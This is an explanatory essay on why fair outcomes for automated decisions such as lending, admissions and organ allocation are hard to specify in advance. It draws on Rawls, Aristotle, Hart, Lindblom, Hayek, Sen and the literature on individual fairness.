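# Epistemic limits on specifying fair outcomes for automated decisions in advance

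## What must be known to fix a fair outcome beforehand

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, wholly or largely by itself, by applying a rule or a model learned from past records. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employment agencies to pick jobseekers for training, and hospitals to decide which patients get extra care. More than 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions where courts use risk assessment tools to inform decisions about release before trial, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

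Specifying a fair outcome in advance means deciding what will count as fair before anyone has seen the individual cases. A caseworker who reviews files one at a time can change her mind about what fairness requires when she sees an unusual one, but a program applies the standard its designers gave it to every file until someone rewrites it. To set that standard correctly, designers need to know a good deal about values, the people concerned and the future. This report examines the limits of that knowledge.

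Research on the fairness of these systems took its present shape after 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts falsely flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds "a hole" at the field's "very center" because scholars often do not make clear what they take fairness to require, and so talk past one another.

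### One loan application

A deliberately simple example comes from Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. Alice applies for a loan. She earns $35,000 a year and has never paid a bill late. The bank's model has two inputs, her income in thousands of dollars (x₁) and her payment record (x₂), which is 0 for no late payments, 1 for some and 2 for many. It gives her probability of default as

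p = S(−0.05x₁ + 1.5x₂)

where S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Beigang simply stipulates the weights −0.05 and 1.5. In a working system they would come from past borrowers, for whom the bank already holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict (here "repaid" or "defaulted"). For Alice the sum in the brackets is −1.75, and p is 14.8%.

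A second component turns the probability into an action. Beigang's rule is to refuse anyone whose risk is 30% or more, so Alice gets her loan. A neighbour with the same income and some late payments would have a risk of 43.8% and be refused. The neighbour would have to earn about $47,000 to bring that risk below 30%.

The 30% threshold has to come from what the bank wants, because it can't be derived from the 14.8%. Suppose the bank gains g on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a default. Lending at default risk p then earns (1 − p)g − pL on average, which is positive whenever p is below g/(g + L). A 30% threshold therefore suits a bank that cares only about profit and loses seven thirds as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. A bank that also gave some weight to the borrower's benefit would lend at higher risks.

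A bank may also have too little money to lend to every applicant. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that can make ten loans and has a hundred applicants, so it ranks them and lends to the top ten. Under that rule, Alice's 14.8% doesn't guarantee her a loan, because she would be refused if ten other applicants were safer.

### Why an accurate prediction does not settle the allocation

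Evidence can show how likely Alice is to repay a loan, but it cannot settle in the same way who should get the money. Beigang points out that a prediction can be accurate, but that calling a decision accurate is a category mistake. Kuppler and colleagues use "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for allocations, and they show how one can be present without the other. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a defensible principle of desert, yet still treat women unfairly because its model underestimates how often they repay.

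Desert is only one of four principles they describe. Under equality, taken as equal treatment, the bank would draw lots. Under need, it would put first the people furthest from a decent life without the money, and Alice's default risk would hardly matter. Under efficiency, it would favour whoever gains most from a loan, who may be neither the safest applicant nor the neediest.

Better prediction does not remove the choice between efficiency and equality of outcomes. Kuppler and colleagues imagine allocating two units of a good among three candidates, A, B and C, whose situations a unit would improve by two, three and four points respectively. Maximizing efficiency means giving the units to B and C, for a total gain of seven. Equalizing outcomes means giving them to A and C, which reduces the total gain to six but lowers the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 is perfect equality,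 from 0.24 to 0.05. The two principles lead to different allocations even though every effect in the example is known exactly.

Beigang makes the same point with university admissions. In his invented data, the model correctly predicts which of eight applicants would succeed, and the university admits two of the four without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Anyone who thinks dyslexia should not affect a person's chance of a place will object to this result, even though the predictions are perfect. Greater accuracy can even make the outcome worse by an egalitarian standard. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) derives this result for public services with very little to hand out, where small gains in precision that would hardly matter under abundance produce much larger disparities.

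Some scholars resist a sharp distinction between a score and its use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a score that wrongly flags more people in one group unfair if the flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Their objection has force because even the choice of what to predict depends on the intended allocation. A bank that predicts default, for example, has already decided that default is what matters. This point is compatible with the account of Kuppler and colleagues, in which the institution first chooses a principle of justice and then derives what to predict from it. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) also keeps the distinction, but argues that correcting either stage alone is not enough. It evaluates a predictor by its errors, the gap in errors between groups, and how far the resulting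 allocation falls short of the best one, by a standard that someone still has to choose.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Whether anyone can say what the best allocation is before a procedure has run depends on whether a fair outcome exists independently of that procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) uses the examples of a cake, a criminal trial and a series of bets to distinguish the possibilities.

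Several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Because the others choose first, the cutter gets the largest share he can by cutting equally. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because people can state the standard for a fair result before the procedure and independently of it, and the procedure is sure to meet that standard. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much is at stake.

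A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence guarantee that result, so a trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man, and the injustice may be nobody's fault.

Fair bets have no independent standard for the right outcome. If people bet freely, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, the final distribution of cash is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. Nobody could have specified the right final holdings beforehand, because any division of the original stock might have resulted. This is pure procedural justice. It requires that the bets actually take place, so nobody can defend a distribution by pointing out that fair bets could have produced it.

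Specifying a fair outcome in advance requires a standard that is independent of the procedure, as in the cake and trial examples. Suppose a designer specifies that the fair outcome is a loan for everyone who would repay. That criterion holds whether or not the system meets it, so a rejected applicant who would have repaid can call her rejection a mistake. If lending were like a series of fair bets, there would be no fair outcome to specify in advance. The designer could specify only the procedure, and the only possible error would be failing to follow it. Because predictions of repayment are sometimes wrong, a lending system with an independent standard is more like the trial than the cake.

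Even a loan lottery, which a designer can write into the program beforehand, specifies only a procedure and leaves open who should win. Kuppler and colleagues treat lotteries as a second-best substitute for equal shares when the good cannot be divided, which makes equal shares an independent standard for judging the lottery.

*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) makes this presupposition explicit. The paper sets pure procedural justice aside and postulates a "moral ground truth", meaning that a person may objectively deserve something even if no workable procedure could discover it. It then proves that such a standard does not secure equal treatment when the procedure is fallible. If a procedure always gives the same result on the same facts and sometimes turns down deserving people, the deserving can be divided by whether their facts lead to success. Everyone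 in one group then succeeds and everyone in the other fails, although they all deserve the same result. Only a flawless procedure, one with an element of chance, or one that gives everybody the same result can guarantee that no such pair of groups exists.

Statisticians can build the same presupposition into their methods. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) estimates the decision each person deserved, treating it as a hidden quantity behind the possibly biased decision on record. The estimate depends on assumptions about how unfairness distorted the record and about what makes the deserved decision fair, and data alone will not supply the second kind.

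Morss rejects Rawls's sorting and argues that pure procedural justice is the better model for what we want from criminal courts. But convicting an innocent man after a proper trial still seems unjust. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) applies the pure conception to machine learning, partly because it is so hard to state a criterion for a fair outcome that doesn't depend on the procedure. Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, however. He required them to be just before their results could count as just, and a bank does not meet that condition merely by following its own rules.

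### What a designer would have to know

Suppose there is an independent standard for lending. To build it into a system correctly, the designer would need to know four things:

1. which values count, and how much
2. which measure expresses them
3. the relevant facts about the applicants
4. what the system will cause once it is in use

Institutions seldom have the values written down. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that American housing authorities rank voucher applicants by a loose mix of ideas about the deserving poor, ties to the local community and health needs. A program needs a more definite rule. Kuppler and colleagues list several ways to combine principles: give each a weight and add up the scores, let a lower principle break ties left by a higher one, or judge each candidate on the criterion where she does worst. These methods can pick different people. Following the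 social theorist Jon Elster, they say that in practice institutions, politicians, candidates and the public bargain over the principle. Such bargaining may explain an agency's choice of rule without showing that the rule is right.

A fairness measure is a formula that scores how equally a system treats groups or individuals. Several common measures cannot all be satisfied at once in ordinary conditions, and choosing a value does not settle which formula to use. According to *Measuring the right thing* (2025), for example, measuring outcomes is enough if a process is just only because it produces the right outcomes often enough, but a process that matters in its own right needs its own measure. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) builds its fairness score by comparing how much different groups can expect to benefit, and the principle of justice determines whether designers should minimise or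 maximise that score.

The designer works with substitutes for the facts. Kuppler and colleagues trace the steps from a value such as medical need to an indicator of it, then to a measurement of the indicator, and then to a prediction of the measurement. Each step can introduce distortion. A hospital that uses past spending as its indicator of need will underestimate how much care poor patients need, because they spend less when equally ill, and even a perfect prediction of spending will preserve this distortion. Kuppler and colleagues concede that we usually cannot check the first step directly, because if we could observe need itself, we would not have to use an indicator.

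Even a good prediction does not show what happens when people act on it. Liu and colleagues argue that putting a prediction system into use amounts to changing policy, and that accurate models sometimes fail to improve anyone's life. In one of their education examples, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. In another, an observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools about likely dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The comparison is rough, since the methods differ and the Georgia trial tested a whole advising programme, not a prediction alone. But a designer who knew only how accurate the two systems were could not have told which would help. Likewise, the bank cannot learn from Alice's 14.8% how a loan or a refusal would affect her.

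### Ways of not knowing

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the facts, including what a decision will cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill knows what would be good for her patient, but not which drug would achieve it. She can still act sensibly by prescribing A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. A lender who wonders whether the people it refuses will turn to costlier lenders faces the same kind of uncertainty.

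Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral standard is correct, even when the facts are known. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* asks whether we should treat doubt about fundamental morality more or less as we treat doubt about ordinary facts. An official choosing among three candidates may know exactly what each would gain and still be unsure whether equality or efficiency should decide, a question that more data about the candidates will not settle.

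Reasonable disagreement persists among informed people who argue in good faith, and it can persist even when both sides are sure of their views. The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one really is riskier. According to the encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness, others point to airport screening, where everyone's bag goes through the machine although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and many people see this equal treatment as fair. A designer who agrees with one side still has to set a rule for people who agree with the other.

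There may also be no determinate answer to know. Rawls thought it "too much to suppose" that most moral problems have a reasonable solution. His own test for just laws and policies often fails to single one out, and then "justice is to that extent likewise indeterminate". Any policy within the permitted range is equally just, and the legislature makes one of them the just policy by properly enacting it. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. He was writing about constitutions and economic policy, but the idea also applies to lending, where Kuppler and colleagues likewise allow that conflicting principles can be equally well justified. If need and desert both bear on who gets a loan, there may be no fact about whether need should count for 40% or 45% of the score. A designer looking for the correct figure would then not find it, and might be unable to tell whether it doesn't exist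 or they haven't looked hard enough. Some scores would still fall outside the permitted range, such as one that marked people down for being left-handed.

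## Whether values can be stated before the cases arise

To set a fair standard for a lending system, a designer would first have to know which values count, and how much. Aristotle, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the economist Friedrich Hayek all gave reasons to doubt that anyone can know enough about this beforehand, but they disagree about what is missing. Better records may help rule-makers who lack facts, but no amount of information about the applicants will help those who have not yet decided how much they care about one value compared with another.

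### Exceptions to a general rule

The oldest of these arguments is in the fifth book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues that every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. A legislator writing a law on such a matter therefore writes what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. When one of those cases arises, the right course is to correct the law by saying what the legislator would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity and ranks it above legal justice, though not above justice as such. He compares a ruling made for a single case to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

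Alice's neighbour, whom the bank refused because of some late payments, could be such a case. Suppose the payments were late because the bank's own computers failed for a week. The people who defined the payment record did not foresee this fact, but they would not hesitate over how to treat it. They already knew that they wanted to pick out unreliable borrowers, and late payments caused by the bank's failure are no evidence of whether this one is unreliable.

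Designers can therefore answer much of Aristotle's argument with better records. A program can hold far more exceptions than a statute, and designers can use each reported mistake to improve the next version. Aristotle would not expect this process to finish, because he locates the error "in the nature of the thing" and not in the law or the legislator. He adds that some matters are beyond the reach of any law and need a decree for the occasion. This is a good reason to expect some errors to remain, and to keep a caseworker or a machine able to judge each case on hand to correct them, but it doesn't give us grounds to doubt that designers know what they want.

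### Aims that nobody has settled yet

Hart thought that rule-makers often don't fully know what they want. His example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a legislature that bans vehicles from a park. The legislature has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that quiet in the park is worth excluding them. It hasn't considered whether quiet is also worth excluding a child's electric toy car.

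A rule banning vehicles from a park is hard to apply to a toy car partly because the word "vehicle" has clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature of general words that Hart calls open texture. But a more exact word would not remove the difficulty, because the legislators have never weighed a little noise against a child's pleasure. Hart traces this to two connected handicaps, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The first leads to the second because people do not settle questions that have not occurred to them. When the legislators do decide about the toy car, they make their original aim more definite.

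Aristotle's test was to ask what the legislator would have said. That question has an answer for the bank's computer failure, but it may have none for the toy car, because the legislators would have to form a view on the spot and might form a different one on another day.

More data would only partly help Hart's legislators. He grants that we could provide for every possibility in advance if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine. A bank with ten million old files is closer to that position than a park authority is. Its staff could search the files for odd combinations and ask the managers how to handle them before launch. But the managers would still have to choose, and the files would not include combinations that no borrower has presented yet.

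Hart uses "formalism" for the attempt to avoid such choices by fixing the meaning of a general word once and applying it the same way in every later case, whatever the consequences. This makes decisions more predictable, but it means settling future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Legislators can avoid formalism by leaving a word vague and letting an official interpret it. Programmers have less room to do this because every term in a program has to be implemented as a test that returns an answer, even if the test is a learned model and the answer is a probability. They can have the program pass doubtful cases to a person, but then they need a test for which cases are doubtful.

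Legislatures nonetheless bind future cases all the time, often with good results, and Hart explains why. People kill one another in widely varying circumstances, but very few of these, such as self-defence, change our view of how much it matters to protect life, and those few are easy to describe. A legislature can therefore rule out killing in advance without blindly prejudging a question that needed weighing. Other rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, work because their content hardly matters as long as everyone knows it.

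Much regulation is harder than this. Hart's example is a legislature that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Anyone can identify the extremes from the start: a rate so high that it exploits the public, or one so low that nobody would run the business. Real disputes fall in between, and Hart says the authority cannot treat them as having one correct answer but has to make a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Legislatures either set up a body to study the particular industry before it writes detailed rules, or adopt a loose standard such as reasonable care and let courts work out its meaning afterwards. The courts' choices need not be arbitrary. In a 1956 essay, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, according to *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* in the Harvard Law Review.

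Automated decisions involve all these kinds of matters. A ban on stopping someone's benefit because of a stranger's debt is about as safe to fix beforehand as the rule against killing. A closing date for applications is a convention, like the rule of the road. Ranking borrowers or patients is more like setting a fair rate, because several considerations matter and any of them can outweigh the others. On Hart's account, designers could write the bans and conventions into the program with some confidence, but should expect to get the weights of these considerations wrong.

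### Weights that people discover by choosing

Lindblom doubted that people could state the weights they give their values, even for familiar choices. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom 1961) restates an argument from his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that choosing between policies depends on how much of one good we would give up for a little more of another. That rate depends on how much of each is at stake, so it shifts from one decision to the next. A voter who says that she values economic security above growth has therefore told us very little about whether she would accept a particular policy offering slightly more of one and slightly less of the other. She can't find the rate by introspection and has to compare actual policies to see which she prefers.

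Lindblom gives the example of a man buying a car. Afterwards we can describe the man as having weighed speed, convenience, status and looks. But he would find it hard to describe his preferences among these, even to himself, except by pointing to the car he bought and the ones he turned down. He may not have thought about looks until he was comparing cars. Policy analysts likewise have trouble saying how much inflation they would tolerate for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them.

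The buyer could have every specification and test result and still not know how much he values a car's looks, or how much he would pay for a better-looking one. More data would help him only by showing which combinations he can have.

In Lindblom's view, government can function because officials don't have to agree about values. A committee can agree on a sales tax even if its members want it for different and even conflicting reasons. But the people who will lose by the tax may not be on the committee. Lindblom replies that when one official neglects a value, somebody else usually takes it up. He imagines a President who plans a highway programme for defence, traffic and economic development. The toll-road authorities make their case when the plan reaches Congress. Years later, churchmen notice that people are driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for ways to bring them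 back. This is a fair picture of how organised groups behave, but refused borrowers are worse placed to object, because each of them may know of only one refusal.

Lindblom argues against settling values before comparing policies, but his argument still allows people to choose a policy before individual cases arrive. His officials, for example, set the tax before anyone pays it. On his account, people could also choose between two draft lending rules, given forecasts of who would get a loan under each.

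### Setting a goal for a program

Designers of automated systems usually set goals before working out policies, an order that Lindblom thought impracticable. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, uses Lindblom's argument to explain why this causes trouble. In a traditional office, officials work out their goals and policies together, and nobody has to write the goals down. Automated decision-making, as people usually conceive it, needs stated goals at the start, because engineers cannot train a model without an objective, meaning a quantity for the software to maximise or minimise. Narayanan argues that officials have no principled way to supply one.

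The program still ends up with an objective. The party that argues longest may get its way. Officials may leave the choice to the engineers, who have no authority to make it for a public agency. The engineers may then pick whatever is technically most convenient, which Narayanan considers worst of all.

Narayanan's example is the allocation of organs for transplant. We may want to save as many lives or add as many years of life as possible. We may also think that some patients deserve an organ more than others, for example that someone with a genetic disease deserves one more than someone whose organ failed because of avoidable choices. There are many other considerations. Narayanan reports that algorithms have favoured the utilitarian ones, which concern total benefit, and calls this a "massive shift in medical ethics" that seems to have happened without much public awareness or debate.

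Even the goal of maximising total benefit becomes less definite when someone has to program it. A team that wants to maximise years of life must decide how far ahead to count. Suppose it stops at five years because its records go no further. A patient of 30 who would gain forty years from a new liver then counts the same as a patient of 65 who would gain ten, since neither can score more than five. The score that Britain introduced in 2018 for matching livers to patients counted only five years, and in 2024 Narayanan and colleagues published an article on whether it systematically excluded younger patients. A team could choose a five-year limit for statistical reasons without discussing what young and old patients are owed.

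What patients deserve is even harder to program. A liver transplant service could score each patient by the years of life they would gain, and add a bonus of *d* years for patients who are not responsible for their illness. Many people would reject any such bonus, which is part of the difficulty. The head of the service probably has no idea how large *d* should be, but she may be able to choose between two patients. Patient A drank heavily and would gain 10 years, while Patient B has an inherited disease and would gain 6. If she gives the liver to B, 6 + *d* must be greater than 10, so *d* is more than 4. If A would gain 25 years instead of 10, she might give the liver to A, which puts *d* below 19.

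Two choices have narrowed *d*, which she could not state directly, to between 4 and 19. More choices might narrow the range further, or they might show that no single value of *d* fits, as Lindblom would predict. For example, she might favour the blameless patient when the gap is 12 years but the other patient when it is only 8, perhaps because one of the blameless patients has young children. The scoring formula would then omit something she cares about.

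Researchers have used concrete choices to value things that are hard to compare. Narayanan describes work by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022), who asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a particular length of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short periods in jail do grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone before trial. They added that no existing risk assessment tool is good enough to identify people who pose such a risk. This method sets a threshold before any defendant appears by asking people for choices instead of principles. However, the choices are hypothetical, and Narayanan acknowledges that other methods might give different answers.

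### What people gain by writing goals down

Stating goals explicitly can be useful even if they are wrong at first, because explicit goals are easier to dispute than a person's judgement. A transplant committee that relies on its members' judgement may have favoured certain patients for years without knowing it. Outsiders can't easily show this, and the members can't correct a tendency they are unaware of. If the committee's preference is a number in a program, a patients' group can work out who loses by it and campaign for a different number.

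Narayanan accepts much of this. He wants agencies to develop ways of specifying goals that a program can use, that reflect a considered compromise among the people concerned, and that the public can read. He also takes Lindblom's warning seriously. People may have to deliberate about values while models are being built and tested, so that they can see what a proposed trade-off does before they commit to it.

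But his own example shows that writing a goal down is not enough. The transplant algorithms had objectives definite enough for a computer to apply, yet the public hardly noticed the change. Somebody also has to publish the goal in a form patients can understand, and people have to look at it.

Explicit goals can also prevent people from reaching an agreement. Two members of a committee may both think that B should get the liver, one because B is blameless and the other because B has waited longer. If the designer insists on a formula, they have to argue about reasons that they could have left alone. Lindblom thought that requiring people to agree on ends as well as means could even endanger political stability. People also often discover that a stated goal is wrong by seeing a case whose result they can't accept. Being able to inspect and correct goals is therefore a reason to write them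 down as drafts, but the first draft may still be wrong, and until it is corrected, its mistakes harm the patients whom the service turns down.

### Knowledge that no authority could collect

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek argued that no authority could assign each member of a society a just share of what it produces, a much larger task than running a transplant service. His argument draws on a view of knowledge he had published in 1945, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* explains. The facts that bear on the best use of a society's resources are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about her own work, wants and surroundings, and nobody ever has them all. Prices allow people to act sensibly on facts they don't have. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to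 know why. An authority that wanted to pay everyone according to merit would have to replace those prices with its own judgement. It would lack the facts to judge by, and it would suppress the signals through which people communicate them.

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Hayek denies that a more powerful computer would make up for the missing facts, because some of them don't exist for anyone to collect. For example, what a price should be emerges only as people buy and sell.

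Hayek's second argument concerns the meaning of justice rather than facts. In a 1976 lecture in Sydney, printed as *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy*, he said that there can be no distributive justice "where no one distributes", because justice is a standard for human conduct and nobody decides on the pattern of incomes in a market. In the *Consolidated preface one volume edition* of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he recalls trying to build the best case he could for social justice and finding the term empty. If he was right about that, a planner who knew everything about everyone would still have no standard to apply.

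Neither argument transfers easily to one agency with one budget. A transplant service does distribute, and it can't excuse its choices as the unplanned result of a market. It needs to know who is waiting for a liver and what each person stands to gain, which is difficult but is the kind of thing doctors study. It doesn't need to know what every good and every person's work is worth to everyone else. Hayek also worried about people who hand out what is not theirs. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a restaurant customer who thinks the waiter deserves $20. He can't take the money from the next table, but if the $20 is his own, he can sensibly ask whether the waiter deserves it. An agency deciding how to spend its lawful budget is closer to the customer using his own money.

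Hayek conceded, at least in principle, that a state could guarantee everyone a basic income, although according to the encyclopedia his rejection of social justice leaves no room for this concession. He also wanted government to provide stable rules that people know in advance. He objected to fixing the results, which puts him close to the view that any outcome of a fair series of bets is fair.

Part of Hayek's argument applies on a smaller scale. A welfare office knows only what it collects on forms and holds in databases, while a claimant's family and neighbours know much more. People also change their behaviour in response to a rule, often in ways that its designers cannot foresee. And the reply that an agency is not an economy gets weaker as one system spreads. If most banks bought their risk scores from the same supplier, the supplier's idea of a good borrower would start to affect who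 could buy a house or open a shop across the country. The supplier would not be setting everyone's income, but it would be making the kind of decision that Hayek wanted to leave to many separate people.

### Comparing two options without knowing the ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people can make things fairer while knowing less than many theories of justice require. They don't have to work out first what a perfectly just society would be like, an approach he associated with Rawls, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Knowing the ideal also wouldn't be enough to rank the alternatives, since someone can be convinced that the *Mona Lisa* is the best of all paintings and still not know whether to prefer a Picasso or a Dalí. Nor is the option closer to the ideal always better.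 A person who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

If Sen is right, designers can improve a system without being able to describe a perfectly fair one. Suppose a liver-matching score gives no credit for any year of life after the fifth, and a transplant service is considering one that counts ten years. Its staff may agree that the new score is better while disagreeing about how many years an ideal score would count and whether it would include desert. Sen's view fits with Lindblom's account, in which officials also compare one policy with another. It is less useful against Hart's argument, because people may not have settled even a comparison between two options until a case forces them to think about it.

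Sen accepts that such rankings will often be incomplete. The head of the transplant service, whose choices put *d* somewhere between 4 and 19, has in effect ranked some pairs of patients and not others. If a patient who drank would gain 3 years more than a blameless one, the blameless patient gets the liver. If the difference is 20 years, the patient who drank gets it. If the difference is 10 years, her choices so far don't settle who gets it. A committee can leave that question open until it meets such a pair, but a program needs an instruction beforehand, even if it is to draw lots or call a doctor.

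## Whether a machine could judge which people are alike

The head of a transplant service may be unable to say how many years of life are worth giving up to favor a more deserving patient, but still be sure that two patients with the same claim to a liver should have the same chance of getting one. Treating like cases alike seems to require less of designers than stating all their values. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues tried to express this principle mathematically, an approach researchers now call individual fairness.

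### A limit on how differently two people may fare

In their framework, a system M gives each person x a set of chances, such as a 90% chance of admission to a university and a 10% chance of rejection. A similarity measure d gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are completely different. A second measure, D, gives the distance between their chances. The system is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

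D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The difference in how a system treats two people must not exceed the difference between them. Many systems meet this condition, including any that gives everyone the same chances, so a university or bank can choose the one that best serves its interests.

Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* gives the example of two university applicants who went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The system gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. One common choice for D is to add up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halve the total, which here gives ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the similarity measure ignores family wealth and puts the two applicants 0.01 apart, the system is unfair, because 0.2 is more than 0.01.

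Suppose another university thinks family wealth is relevant, because students who run out of money drop out. Its measure puts the same two applicants 0.25 apart, so the same chances count as fair. The measure would also allow the university to reverse the chances and give the poorer applicant 0.9, because the condition limits the difference between two people's chances but doesn't determine who gets the higher one.

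The condition also rules out most sharp cut-offs. A bank that refuses everyone with a default risk of 30% or more will certainly lend to an applicant at 29.9% and certainly not to one at 30.1%, so D equals 1. Unless its similarity measure treats these two applicants as completely different, the bank must lower the chance of a loan gradually as risk rises, by drawing lots among people near the threshold. Fleisher notes that Johnson and Jordan, who studied a similar principle in law, objected that it would forbid a minimum driving age.

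The framework therefore depends on d, the measure of how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues say that d should ideally express "ground truth", and otherwise the best approximation that society can agree on. They want it to be public and open to revision, and say that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the hardest parts of their framework.

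### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher thinks that individual fairness is a useful check but can't be the definition of fairness. The simplest objection is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. A program that rejects every university applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does one that raises everyone's reoffending risk score by the same arbitrary amount.

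The second objection concerns a popular way of obtaining d, which is to ask people how similar pairs of applicants are and train a model on their answers. Averaging over many judges removes their random errors but leaves any bias they share. Fleisher recommends checking the results with measures that compare whole groups, since these can reveal a bias that nobody would notice in a single pair.

Fleisher's third and more fundamental objection is that choosing a similarity measure already requires a view about fairness. Two universities might both want to admit students who will succeed. At the first, racism on campus holds black students back, so a system trained on past decisions learns to prefer white applicants. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have had less access to coaching. Its measure treats a white applicant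 with 1400 points as close to a black applicant with 1250. Both universities can write down a similarity measure that their system satisfies, so the inequality alone can't support Fleisher's view that the second policy is better.

A defender can reply that the inequality still helps people apply judgements they have already made. A regulator could ask a panel about a few hundred pairs of applicants, build a measure from the answers, and use it to search millions of decisions for ones that contradict the panel's answers. Fleisher finds this promising, but only for tasks where the panel's values can be expressed in a single measure.

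The fourth objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them against each other. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the admissions test. Then the committee learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320. If the two had been equal before, the extra 20 points should make the committee prefer Claire. But it seems reasonable for the committee to remain undecided, even though it would prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300.

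Fleisher argues that no distance can represent these judgements. Bridget is at distance 0, or nearly 0, from both Claire with 1300 and Claire with 1320, because the committee can't choose in either case. The two versions of Claire are further apart, because one is plainly better. But a distance has to obey the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly. Here, going from one Claire to the other by way of Bridget would be shorter.

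This argument assumes that distance measures how much two people's claims differ in strength. A designer could remove the contradiction by saying instead that Bridget and Claire are very different people and putting them 0.4 apart. But the university could then give Bridget a 90% chance and Claire a 50% chance, although the committee thinks neither has the stronger claim. The mathematics was supposed to prevent such unequal treatment.

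If Fleisher is right, there is sometimes no exchange rate between two values to discover, even in the concrete choices that Lindblom relied on.

### Borrowers with the same risk and different histories

In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), the philosophers Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe an American mortgage lender whose system predicts defaults accurately. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live near a polluting highway, in a district with poor schools where lenders once refused to do business because of the residents' race. A fourth applicant has the same credit risk but none of these disadvantages. The lender refuses all four, and by its own measure it has treated like cases alike.

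Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that it hasn't, because injustice helps to explain why the first three are risky. Better predictions wouldn't help, since the current ones are already accurate and will stay so as long as the injustice lasts. Removing race from the data wouldn't help much either, because other facts carry the same information. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can indicate race, because districts where lenders used to refuse mortgages tend to have more paving and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. Putting race and sex back in and adding up their separate effects isn't enough either. A refusal may harm a Black woman more than a white woman in a similar financial position, because it combines with refusals the Black woman meets elsewhere.

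They conclude that finding the relevant similarities takes "deliberative capacities uniquely available to human agents". An official commits what they call doxastic negligence (negligence in forming beliefs) by deciding what treatment someone should get purely on the basis of a program's output, without considering whether the output settles the question. The official can be negligent even if the belief is correct. Officials who don't know how far injustice explains an applicant's risk should suspend judgement, look for more information, and give the applicant the benefit of the doubt in the meantime.

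Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that officials can suspend belief and still act, so their advice need not halt decisions even though injustice affects so many of them. A lender, for example, can approve more loans for disadvantaged groups under a provisional rule and revise the rule as it learns more. They add that efficiency is worth little if it means repeating an injustice quickly and on a large scale.

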